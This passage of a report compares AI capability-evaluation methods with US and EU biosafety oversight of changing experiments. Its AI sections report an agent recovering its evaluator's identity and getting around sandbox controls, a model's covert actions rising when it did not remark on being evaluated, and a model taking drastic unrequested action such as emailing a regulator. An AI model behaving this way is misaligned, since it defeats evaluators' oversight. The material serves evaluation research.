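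The exploratory runs still belong in the report. One of them may contain the only success, and a single success is enough to support the claim that the model can do the task. Readers also need to know how many configurations she tried.

"Fresh" has to mean that nothing carries over, so the model should start again without its earlier notes or files. This is hard to guarantee with a live connection, because restarting the sandbox doesn't remove what earlier runs left online.

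Researchers in other fields strengthen this remedy with preregistration, publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. Psychologists took it up after a crisis of confidence in their results. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies and found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. In her template for AI experiments, researchers specify the exact model version, the full prompt, and the limits on tokens and retries. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory. For an evaluator who has been widening access, the equivalent disclosure is a list of every grant and what happened after it.

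A preregistered plan proves little if the researcher has already run the experiment in private, which is easy to do with a released model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In one of their tests, models judged whether people or AI had written scientific peer reviews from 2020. Public chatbots were not yet widely available, so any finding that AI had written a substantial share of the reviews was false. Of the set-ups that produced a false finding on one model, 73.9% did not produce it on the next. When they preregistered their own experiment, six of seven such set-ups did not produce the false finding on the new model.

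Their solution doesn't quite fit a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the evaluator has to learn about the current model before its release and can't wait for the next one. A closer equivalent would be a second range on which neither she nor the model has practised. If the configuration she settled on in the first range does badly on the second, she has probably tuned it to the first.

Both papers concern experiments on AI behaviour or the use of models as research tools. In capability testing, AISI's 2025 elicitation protocol comes close to the same idea. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, asks whether developers preregistered an evaluation's design before building it. A "yes" would be reassuring about how they chose the tasks, but it wouldn't show whether somebody opened a connection halfway through a study. Publishing the full plan in advance could also put details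 of secret test ranges into a model's training data. A timestamped plan that stays private until the study ends would avoid this.

### Methods that allow for looking early

An evaluator who can't run a separate confirmatory phase, or who wants to draw conclusions as she goes, can divide the permitted error in advance. If she plans five comparisons and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, she can test each at the 1% level, since 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%. If she doesn't know how many grants of access she will make, she can allow 2.5% for the first comparison, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving. The total never exceeds 5%, but by the fifth comparison she has only about 0.16% left and needs very strong evidence.

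Anytime-valid methods let an evaluator check the results after every run and stop whenever she likes. One such test works like a series of bets. To look for evidence that the model succeeds more than 10% of the time, she starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 4 after each success and by 2/3 after each failure. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the score stays level on average, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. If the rate is lower, the score tends to shrink. In either case, by a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she continues.

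| Run | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0.67 |
| 2 | Success | 2.67 |
| 3 | Failure | 1.78 |
| 4 | Success | 7.11 |
| 5 | Success | 28.4 |

After the fifth run, she can stop and reject a rate of 10% or less. If that run had failed, the score would have dropped to 4.7 and she could have continued.

This test remains valid even when access changes. She can choose each configuration after seeing the previous result, provided that she counts every run and sets its multipliers before it starts. A score of 20 is then evidence that the model exceeded 10% in at least one of the configurations she tried. The score doesn't identify which one or estimate a rate, so she would still want fresh runs for those questions.

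AI evaluators have begun to use related tools, though mainly to save money. AISI's *Early Stopping* documents a feature of its Inspect framework that can skip further attempts at a task once results are consistent. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a program that ends sampling when an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It records the reason for each decision and requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since a rare success may be the most important result of a test. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores.

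Pilditch, in *Knowing When to Stop*, bases optstop on Bayesian statistics and aims for precise estimates rather than a limit on false alarms. Still, stopping because an estimate is precise is much safer than stopping because the model has finally succeeded. Optstop also groups results by model and by settings that affect performance, such as the token budget. By the same logic, a new affordance should start a new group, and the evaluator would have to build up precision from scratch.

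### Changing the sandbox after every round

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which evaluators repeatedly changed the conditions in response to what an agent had just done, though they were removing access rather than adding it. The researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, initially blocked outside network access except for a route to the language models it needed, and asked it to find out how and why they had deployed it.

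The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and learned a staff member's full name from a username. It also worked out which cloud provider AISI used and how part of the internal system was organised. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand customised models, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research.

After each round, the researchers tried to close the gaps, but the agent repeatedly found another way to recover the same information. For example, when they added a layer to hide AISI's internal addresses, the agent bypassed it by connecting directly to outside services and found AISI's name in those services' security certificates.

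The first success showed that the sandbox leaked. Each later success showed more, because the agent got the same information with fewer routes open. With escalation, by contrast, a success that comes only after a fifth grant of access shows less than a success at the start, because it may depend on everything the evaluator added.

The rounds don't provide a success rate, because the researchers designed each version of the sandbox to block what the agent had done in the previous one. Even if the agent had found nothing in a later round, AISI would have learned only that it had closed the routes this agent tried, not that the sandbox was secure. Because the researchers had asked the agent to investigate, its success is also weak evidence of how often an agent would snoop unprompted.

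Evaluators running such rounds also have to decide what the agent keeps in memory from earlier rounds. An agent that already has the operator's name only has to confirm it, which is easier than discovering it. Starting each round with a new copy of the agent avoids this, but evaluators who want to imitate a persistent attacker may prefer to keep the memory.

### When the model knows that it is in a test

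OpenClaw also concluded that it was in an evaluation sandbox, based on how AISI had deployed it and its knowledge of AISI's work. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can distort tests of capability as well as propensity. Removing identifying details may not solve the problem because, as AISI points out, an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test.

The best evidence that awareness of being evaluated matters comes from experiments that edit a model's reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports one that measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. When researchers removed the model's remarks about being in an evaluation, covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A change of this size could easily hide the effect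 of a new affordance or be mistaken for one.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings and should assume that awareness is always present. Apollo would benefit from that access itself, but the o3 result supports its point that reading a model's answers isn't enough.

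Making a test more convincing can change what it measures. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their simulated tests look more like real use, concerning behaviour increased in three models and decreased in GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier bad behaviour was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. This happened when a scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to. The more realistic tests never created that situation, so GPT-5.5's better score doesn't show that it would behave better in it.

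The same difficulty arises when the evaluator opens a connection on the third day. The model may act differently because it can now reach something useful, or because a connection that appears after days of failure looks like a trap. She could partly separate these explanations by starting new runs with the connection already in place. If the model uses the connection freely in those runs but avoids it when it appears midway, the timing probably made it suspicious. If the model behaves the same way in both cases, she still can't rule out that it recognised both as tests.

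## What do biosafety rules require when an experiment changes?

Biologists dealt with mid-study changes long before AI evaluators did. A laboratory gets permission to study a microbe under certain conditions, then something unexpected happens and a researcher wants to change those conditions to learn more. The main US rules on this date back to 1976, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. The written requirements are fairly clear, though researchers pursuing a surprising result may not always follow them.

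### Biosafety levels and committees

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Its Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules (current edition April 2024) cover most genetic engineering at the institutions it supports. They describe four biosafety levels, from Level 1, the least strict, to Level 4, the strictest. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features. Researchers can also add a biological barrier by using a strain that is unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory.

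A separate scale ranks microbes from Risk Group 1, which don't cause disease in healthy adults, to Risk Group 4, which are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually can't prevent or treat. The biosafety level often has the same number as the risk group, but it also depends on what the researchers are doing. Dengue viruses belong to Risk Group 2, and researchers may grow them at Level 2, but NIH recommends stricter containment for experiments that infect animals with them. The Guidelines also warn that combining genetic sequences can produce an organism more dangerous than any of its sources. A reviewer who checks each sequence separately could miss this, just as an evaluator who considers a password and a connection separately could miss the risk of giving a model both.

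Each institution has an Institutional Biosafety Committee, which reviews proposed experiments and decides whether the planned containment is adequate. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. Members can't help decide on a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in. If the institution works at Level 3 or 4, the committee must also include a biological safety officer, who inspects the laboratories and investigates accidents.

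### What needs approval before work starts

The Guidelines sort experiments by how much review they need.

| Experiment | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe a drug resistance it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control | NIH's director and the committee, before the start and after public notice |
| Copying the genes for extremely potent toxins | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee, before the start |
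| Putting engineered genetic material into people | The committee and any other regulators, before the start |
| Most engineering of disease-causing microbes, and much work with animals | The committee, before the start |
| Lower-risk work, such as experiments using only harmless microbes | The committee, but researchers may start once they have notified it |
| Exempt work | Nobody, under these rules |

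An institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research has to apply the Guidelines to all such projects, including those that someone else pays for. If it doesn't, NIH can cut its funding or require it to get NIH's approval in advance for every one of them.

### The duty to ask before changing anything

The most important clause for mid-study changes applies to the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project. She must "initiate or modify no recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecule research" that needs the biosafety committee's prior approval "until that research or the proposed modification thereof has been approved". She therefore needs the committee's permission before changing such an experiment, just as she does before starting one.

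Another clause requires the researcher to submit the original protocol and "any subsequent changes" for approval or disapproval. Its two examples are a new source of DNA and a new combination of host organism and the vehicle used to carry DNA into it. The Guidelines list lower-risk work among the research that needs prior approval, but elsewhere they let researchers begin it as soon as they have notified the committee.

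Under these clauses, her reason for wanting the change doesn't matter. If the original protocol describes a second stage, the committee can review both stages together, and she presumably needs no further permission to start the second. If she thinks of the second stage after seeing a strange result, she has to go back to the committee. The reporting rules cover accidental changes, such as a spill or a failure of containment.

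### Who may lower containment, and on what evidence

A committee generally can't lower containment by itself. Researchers need express approval from NIH's Office of Science Policy for any containment level that differs from the one in the Guidelines. The few exceptions are mostly for putting DNA from a dangerous microbe into a harmless one.

In these experiments, the researchers bear the burden of proof. When the DNA comes from a microbe in Risk Group 4, they may work at Level 2 if they have demonstrated that they're using only a fragment of its genome that is totally and irreversibly defective. Without that demonstration, they have to work at Level 4, even though the fragment may well be harmless.

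A weakened strain may qualify for lower containment if researchers have shown that it has irreversibly lost the features that made it dangerous. Before lowering containment for certain engineered influenza viruses, a committee should consider whether tests in at least two animal models show that the new virus is weaker than its parent. When researchers build an organism with genetic sequences from several sources, they should initially assume that each sequence still does what it did in its original host.

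All of this evidence is about the organism. A laboratory's clean safety record at Level 3 would be much weaker support for moving to Level 2, because the stricter containment may have prevented accidents. Similarly, 100 uneventful runs in a sealed sandbox are weak support for connecting a model to the internet, because the sandbox may have prevented harm.

### NIH's revision of its rules

NIH (2025) announced on 9 September 2025 that it would modernise its biosafety oversight. It held six regional listening sessions, released a draft policy on 19 August 2026 (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026) and took comments until 19 October. In slides from June, NIH (2026) said it planned to publish the final policy in the autumn, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December. The draft would take effect six months after final publication, so the current Guidelines should still apply at the end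 of 2026 even if the final policy has already been published.

NIH (2026) has also published a side-by-side comparison of the current and proposed rules. These are the differences that matter most when an experiment changes:

| | Current Guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with engineered genetic material | Work with biohazards generally, including unmodified microbes that cause disease in people |
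| Changes that need approval first | Any later change to a covered protocol | Changes that could affect the original safety assessment |
| Who approves a minor change | The full committee | One member or a small group, who must notify the committee |
| Who may lower containment | NIH, with a few exceptions | The committee for Risk Group 2. For Groups 3 and 4, NIH decides the first request, and committees may then approve work that NIH has already allowed at the lower level |
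| Reporting | Within 30 days for most significant problems, and immediately for some exposures | Within 24 hours for serious incidents, with a full report within 30 days |

A committee asking NIH to lower containment would have to describe the microbe and every planned experiment, provide its own risk assessment, propose a containment level for each operation, and supply data showing that the microbe has become weaker or lost a function. Approvals would last at most three years, after which the investigator would have to apply again from the beginning.

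The draft is stricter about openness. Institutions would have to post all their incident reports online, including those on minor incidents that NIH doesn't need to see. At Levels 3 and 4, they would have to report possible releases caused by equipment failures even if the backup systems worked. They could also send confidential reports of near misses to a new national data centre, and NIH couldn't use these for enforcement unless the incident had led to an infection or a release into the environment. That limit seems sensible, because people are more likely to admit a near miss if they can't lose their funding for it.

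### One step at a time in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) covers a more drastic change of conditions, the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms into the environment, where no specific containment limits their contact with people and nature. According to its preamble, caution is needed because living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and the effects of a release may be irreversible.

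The preamble also sets out the "step by step" principle. Researchers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if their evaluation of the earlier steps' effects on health and the environment indicates that they can. A modified crop might go from a closed greenhouse to a small isolated plot, and later to several fields. Before any release, researchers must submit a risk assessment and an emergency plan to the national authority and wait for its consent. If somebody releases an organism without permission, the member state must make sure that the release ends, work to repair the damage begins, and the public is informed.

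The principle works only if each step can reveal something about the danger of the next. A greenhouse trial can show whether a plant produces fertile pollen, but not how far wild insects will carry it. This is a reason to keep the steps small, because a small plot exposes the surroundings to a little of the risk of a large field, and researchers can learn about that risk before much is at stake.

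AMI's *EU Directive on the Deliberate Release into the Environment*, a note on a public consultation, describes a proposed European Biotech Act that would amend the directive and add provisions for genetically modified microorganisms.

### When research becomes dangerous midway

The NIH Guidelines are mostly about keeping organisms inside the laboratory. A separate set of US policies covers research that could make a microbe more dangerous or produce knowledge that someone could misuse. These policies have changed twice since 2024.

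The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) put two categories of federally funded work under special review, including research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. One of its guiding principles was that biological research can produce unanticipated results, so reviewers had to assess both the experiment and its results throughout the research. A project that was harmless when it was funded could therefore come under review later.

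That policy took effect on 6 May 2025. The same month, Executive Order 14292 called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which enhances a biological agent in ways that could make it more harmful. According to NIH instructions quoted in a University of Maine notice to researchers, the agency would end support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the others at least until the new policy was in place. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed its deadline for that policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, saw no practical reason for the delay.

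The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, defined by seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, combined with the possibility of serious harm to society. Work that could potentially lead to one of these outcomes can still get funding, but only after an independent review body has examined it. An investigator who discovers a problem partway through has to do the following:

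| What she discovers | What she must do |
|---|---|
| Work that nobody had flagged may count as potentially dangerous | Halt, analyse the risks and benefits with her institution's reviewers, and inform the funding agency |
| In work already reviewed, the research or its context has changed in a way that raises the risk | Halt, and notify her institution and the agency, which may require a new safety plan or another review |
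| Any of her work may meet the definition of dangerous research | Halt immediately, and notify her institution and the agency within 24 hours |

Because the second row includes the word "context", an approval can lapse even if the investigator has changed nothing. For example, a drug that made an experiment acceptable might stop working against the microbe. Similarly, AISI's old judgement about internet access went out of date when more capable models arrived.

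An investigator or institution that fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose its current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. But an investigator who does report it will probably lose the project, because the government no longer funds such work. Researchers therefore have a reason to interpret ambiguous results as harmless. The policy addresses this mainly by allowing the review body to audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous.

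The new system isn't fully in place. The policy allows 90 days to set up the review body, 120 days for agencies to issue guidance to institutions, and 180 days for institutions to set up their own reviewers, so the last deadline falls in January 2027. The suspension under the executive order continues until the guidance and the review system exist, so it probably still governs much of this research at the end of 2026. In August, Cobb (2026) pointed out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that projects NIH paused in June 2025 were still on hold. When research is paused, somebody needs the authority to end the pause and a deadline for doing so.

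Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports a broader objection from specialists in infectious disease and biosafety, who fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. This objection applies mainly to the ban. A duty to stop and ask is easier to defend, provided the answer comes reasonably soon.

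### What should an investigator see coming?

Rules like these need a test for risks that haven't yet materialised. The 2024 policy referred to research that people could "reasonably" anticipate would create or use an enhanced pathogen. The 2026 policy defines research as having "the potential" for an outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". They needn't be confident that it will happen, but an outcome they consider technically possible and highly unlikely doesn't count.

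The test depends on what experts in the field would expect, so an investigator can't defend herself by saying she didn't think of an outcome. She also has to reapply the test as the work goes on. Experts might have thought an outcome highly unlikely when the project began, but quite likely after three experiments had brought the work close to it. She doesn't break the rules by failing to foresee a dangerous result that no expert would have predicted, but if one appears, she still has to recognise it, stop the work and report it.

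The policy gives no number for "non-trivial", and experts could easily disagree about whether a 1% chance qualifies. The test also applies to each piece of research separately. If an institution runs 50 independent projects, each with a 1% chance of a dangerous outcome, every project might pass as highly unlikely to cause one, even though the chance of at least one across the institution is about 39%.

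### When is a change big enough to matter?

The three sets of rules differ in purpose and legal force, but all tie permission to the conditions the researchers described when they asked for it.

| | What reopens the decision | Who can loosen the conditions | What happens after an unexpected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | Any later change to a covered protocol | NIH, with a few exceptions | The investigator reports significant problems and may need stricter containment |
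| EU directive | Each further step towards release | The national authority | The next step has to wait if the evaluation doesn't support it |
| US policy of July 2026 | A change in the research or its context that raises the risk | The funding agency, which must approve changes to a safety plan | The investigator halts the work if it may be dangerous |

Only the July 2026 policy has a general duty to halt. Under the Guidelines, a surprising result doesn't by itself require researchers to stop an experiment, although a strain that turns out to be more hazardous than its parent may need stricter containment.

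None of these rules defines precisely how large a change must be to need review. The Guidelines require approval for "any" change, though this surely isn't meant to include trivial ones such as a new brand of gloves. NIH's draft uses a more realistic test, which is whether a change could affect the original safety assessment. It also allows a quicker review of "minor amendments" but doesn't define them. The Guidelines openly rely on judgement, describing risk assessment as "ultimately a subjective process" and acknowledging that they can't anticipate every situation.

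The investigator who wants a change is also the first to assess it. The committee reviews her assessment and can refer hard cases to NIH, but only if she submits the change. If she decides it is too small to mention, nobody else may hear of it. Periodic inspections can catch some of these cases. So can routinely asking which part of the original safety argument a change affects and recording the answer, even when it is "none".

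### An amendment from request to decision

Suppose a laboratory has its committee's approval to study a modified, weakened strain of a Risk Group 2 bacterium at Level 2. The approval covers the strain, the source of the added DNA, the planned experiments and the containment. A few months in, the investigator notices that some of the bacteria are unexpectedly forming clumps. To find out why, she wants to make the bacteria glow by adding a gene from a different organism, and to watch them under a better microscope, which is in a Level 1 room.

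She writes a request that lists the two changes separately, with her own assessment of each. While she waits, she can continue the experiments the committee has already approved, but she can't start either new one. One committee member works on the project, so he answers questions but takes no part in the decision.

The glowing gene comes from a new source of DNA, which is one of the Guidelines' examples of a change that investigators must submit. The committee easily approves this part because it finds no reason to think that the gene would make the strain more harmful, and the work would stay at Level 2.

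The microscope is harder to approve because using it would mean handling the bacteria with less containment. The investigator argues that nobody in her laboratory has ever fallen ill and that the strain is weaker than its parent. The committee replies that her staff have always worked at Level 2, so their good health is little evidence that Level 1 would be safe. Her data also don't show that the strain has irreversibly lost its ability to cause disease. Even if she had convinced the committee, NIH would have had to decide whether to lower containment. Under the August 2026 draft, the committee could decide this itself because the bacterium is in Risk Group 2. Under the same draft, a single member could probably have approved the glowing gene as a minor amendment.

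The committee therefore sends back the second part of the request. UNT Health's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Registration form Submission, review and approval Process* calls this kind of outcome "Requires Modification To Secure Approval". A member asks whether the microscope could go into the Level 2 room instead. It can, but this adds a week's delay and requires a new rule for cleaning the microscope before anyone takes it out again. The investigator revises her request and the committee approves it, so she can study the clumps while keeping the bacteria at Level 2.

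## Did biosafety rules hold when researchers pursued a surprising result?

The investigator with the clumping bacteria saw something odd, asked for permission and waited for an answer. The process was less orderly in four real cases. Any approval the researchers had didn't settle what to do about their result, and the people who might have objected tended to hear about it late.

### A mouse virus that was too deadly

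In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations reported making a much deadlier strain of the mousepox virus. According to *Dual-use decision making*, the strain killed all the mice that had no immunity, all the vaccinated mice, and 60% of the genetically resistant mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people feared that somebody could use the work to make a human poxvirus that vaccines wouldn't stop.

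Containment rules don't help much with this kind of danger, because a laboratory can contain a virus perfectly and still publish how to make it. So the debate was mostly about publication. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government decided that publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without considering the consequences. This is a good argument for warning other researchers, but a warning can be much less detailed than a scientific paper.

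The experiment made policymakers think about research that people can use for good or harm, but Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, believe the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed had a far greater effect on oversight. They advise Australia to make independent review a condition of public funding, because scientists, like most interest groups, prefer to regulate themselves.

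### Bird flu and a voluntary pause

In 2011, it became known that two NIH-funded teams had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led the team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one at the University of Wisconsin. Unlike the mousepox result, this one was foreseeable, because the teams were studying whether the virus could spread between mammals. A reviewer could have asked in advance what the teams should do if it could, but judging by the argument that followed, nobody had agreed on an answer.

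Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reports the researchers' argument that the work would help people detect an emerging pandemic and develop drugs and vaccines against it. They also argued that such a virus might emerge in nature anyway. In the closing line of a 2013 letter, quoted by MDedge, they concluded from this natural risk that the benefits outweighed the risks. The natural risk makes the knowledge more valuable, but it doesn't show that the value exceeds the extra risk from the laboratory, which somebody would have to estimate separately.

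The first dispute was over publication. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to leave out key details. The government endorsed the request, which many scientists saw as a threat to academic freedom. The board reversed its position in March 2012. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, but 6 of its 18 members still opposed publishing certain details of Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

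Meanwhile, the researchers had voluntarily paused their work on 20 January 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. They had planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted just over a year, so they were evidently willing to wait. In January 2013, 40 scientists declared it over in countries that had dealt with the safety questions. The United States was still writing its funding rules, so Kawaoka had to wait, but Fouchier planned to start again within a few weeks on the work that NIH didn't fund.

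The people who wanted to resume had therefore decided when to do so. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible", because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. He also complained that researchers and funders with possible conflicts of interest had dominated the official meetings. *Nature* agreed in an editorial that an independent analysis was still missing, but credited the pause with better explanations of safety precautions and closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, supported the research and trusted both team leaders. He worried more about less careful laboratories that might use the published details.

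*Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* describes US policies of March 2012 and September 2014, under which funding agencies reviewed research on 15 pathogens and toxins if people could reasonably anticipate one of seven outcomes. In October 2014, the White House paused funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. All of these rules depended on what reviewers expected to happen. A funder needs something else to deal with unexpected results, such as a measurement that shows when researchers should stop.

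### A limit on virus growth

NIH tried this with EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. In 2014, NIH's infectious-disease institute, NIAID, gave EcoHealth a grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China did some of the work under an agreement with EcoHealth.

In May 2016, NIAID read a progress report and asked whether EcoHealth's experiments with hybrid viruses fell under the funding pause. EcoHealth answered that the hybrids were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It also volunteered to stop all experiments with any hybrid that grew better than certain benchmarks, inform NIAID and help decide what to do next. NIAID concluded that the pause didn't apply and set the limit at 1 log, a factor of ten.

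This was a good stop condition in several ways. It existed before the experiment, contained a number, and told the researchers what to do and whom to contact. But it didn't stay the same for long. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), a decision by NIH's parent department, records its history:

| Award notice | What EcoHealth had to do if growth exceeded 1 log | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
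| 2016 | Stop all experiments with the virus and send NIAID the data | The parent strain |
| May 2017 | Nothing stated, because NIH left the condition out by mistake | – |
| June 2018 | Notify NIAID immediately; further research might need review | Wild strains |
| July 2019 | Nothing stated, because NIAID judged that the new work didn't need it | – |

The 2018 version no longer required EcoHealth to stop. It also compared a hybrid's growth with that of a wild strain instead of its parent, a change that can matter as much as the number. A hybrid that produces 12 times as much virus as its parent but only 6 times as much as a wild strain would exceed the 2016 limit but not the 2018 one.

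Neither version specified when to measure growth, in what kind of cells or animals, or how to treat measurement error. Suppose a hybrid really grows five times as well as its parent, which is half the limit, and measurements are typically off by a factor of two. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, about 16% of measurements will exceed the limit. Over five experiments, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%. A researcher who sees one high measurement can plausibly call it noise, and may well be right. The condition could have prevented this argument by requiring her to stop at the first high measurement and repeat it only with permission.

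### The report that came two years late

EcoHealth's progress report for the grant's fifth year, which ended in May 2019, was due that September but arrived on 3 August 2021. NIH concluded from it that one experiment had probably exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately.

EcoHealth disagreed on both points. It said that NIH had misinterpreted the experiment, and that it had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report, submitted on time in 2018. It had also emailed NIH a copy and asked for a meeting. NIH's experts compared the two reports and thought it more likely than not that they described different experiments.

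If EcoHealth was right about the date, the experiment probably took place while the condition was missing from the award notice, although HHS maintains that the condition applied throughout. EcoHealth's date would also mean that NIH had the result in 2018 and raised no concerns. The Democratic staff of a House subcommittee, who were critical of EcoHealth, found that the growth shown in both reports arguably exceeded the limit.

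The original laboratory notebooks might have settled the matter. NIH asked for them in November 2021 and again in January 2022, but they were in Wuhan. EcoHealth forwarded the requests but never received the notebooks. Its president, Peter Daszak, relied on his collaborator there, who told him by phone that the two experiments were the same. In EcoHealth's defence, 18 months before asking for the records, NIH had ordered it to stop paying the Wuhan institute, and relations with China were very bad by the time of the requests. But EcoHealth's agreement with the institute had never included the required right of access to the institute's records.

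HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) faulted both NIH and EcoHealth but didn't judge the virology. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual progress report doesn't count as immediate notice, but found that NIH had never explained how or how quickly EcoHealth should give that notice. NIH's rules also required it to ask about a missing report within 30 days, but it waited almost two years.

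The grant's fifth year began in June 2018, so even if EcoHealth had filed its annual report on time, NIH might not have read about a result from the first week until almost 16 months later. The report was late, and any result from that year that EcoHealth hadn't reported earlier took between 26 and 38 months to reach NIH.

EcoHealth said it had uploaded the report in July 2019 but that NIH's online system had locked it out before it could submit. NIH's logs showed no lockout, and showed that EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days in the following two years. In an October 2021 email, Daszak wrote instead that EcoHealth had assumed it no longer needed to file the report because NIH had renewed the grant.

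In 2023 HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five. By then EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak, promised an independent monitor and given up engineering viruses, but HHS thought these changes came too late to be convincing. HHS based its decision on EcoHealth's conduct, including the late report, the missing records and the lockout story. It relied on NIH's reading of the experiment, so it is still disputed whether the virus exceeded the limit. NIH told the auditors that it didn't believe either experiment was connected with the virus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

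Some of the gaps have since closed. NIAID's new grant to EcoHealth in June 2020 again required it to stop work and give notice if certain results appeared. The auditors recommended that NIH define "immediate notification", and NIH agreed. The U.S. Government's policy of July 2026 sets a 24-hour deadline, which leaves less room for argument about timing.

### Did Boston University have to tell anyone?

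In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study of why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus was relatively mild. They had made a hybrid of omicron and an older strain and tested it on mice. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice (Gillum and Vogel, 2022), though it might have turned out as mild as omicron.

The university's biosafety committee and Boston's Public Health Commission had both reviewed and approved the work, and the team worked at Biosafety Level 3. But nobody had cleared the study with NIAID. *BU lab wasn't required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH* (Branswell, 2022) reports that the laboratory's director, Ronald Corley, said the university didn't need NIH's permission because it had paid for the research itself.

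The paper nonetheless acknowledged grants from NIAID, and NIH asked the university about them. Boston University's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories* treats this as a question about how researchers credit their funders, not about safety. When asked whether the team should have informed the agency, NIAID official Emily Erbelding said, "We wish that they would have, yes," a quote that NTD's *Fauci’s Agency Now Scrutinizing University Study of Hybrid COVID Strain* repeats from the news site STAT. Her answer expresses regret but doesn't establish that the university had broken a rule. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* also found it unclear whether the study had violated any rules.

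The two sides also disagreed about whether the virus had become more dangerous. The university said the research had made it less dangerous, which makes sense only compared with the older strain. Critics compared the hybrid with omicron, which was milder, and worried about a virus that could evade many antibodies, as omicron does, but cause worse disease. Both comparisons are legitimate, and the rules didn't specify which one to use. EcoHealth's condition had at least included a specific comparison, though NIH later changed it.

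The researchers had another reasonable defence. CBS News reports that they pointed to similar experiments that had caused no controversy, including one with co-authors from the Food and Drug Administration. A university could easily have concluded that its own study was acceptable if government scientists had done much the same thing without objection.

Zimmer and Mueller (2022) explain how studies escaped federal review. NIH vetted proposals when it considered funding them, so it could miss experiments that researchers thought of later or that didn't rely directly on federal money. The virologist Angela Rasmussen told them that the review process was "kind of a black box" for researchers and needed a dramatic overhaul.

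The July 2026 policy partly closes this gap. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must evaluate all their life-science research, whoever funds it. Once a year, they must also report potentially dangerous projects that have other funding to their main federal funder. But the policy only encourages them to write a risk assessment for those projects, and with yearly reporting, the news could again arrive many months late. Institutions without federal money don't have to report at all. According to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, the government now provides less than half of life-science funding.

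### Who decides that a limit has been crossed?

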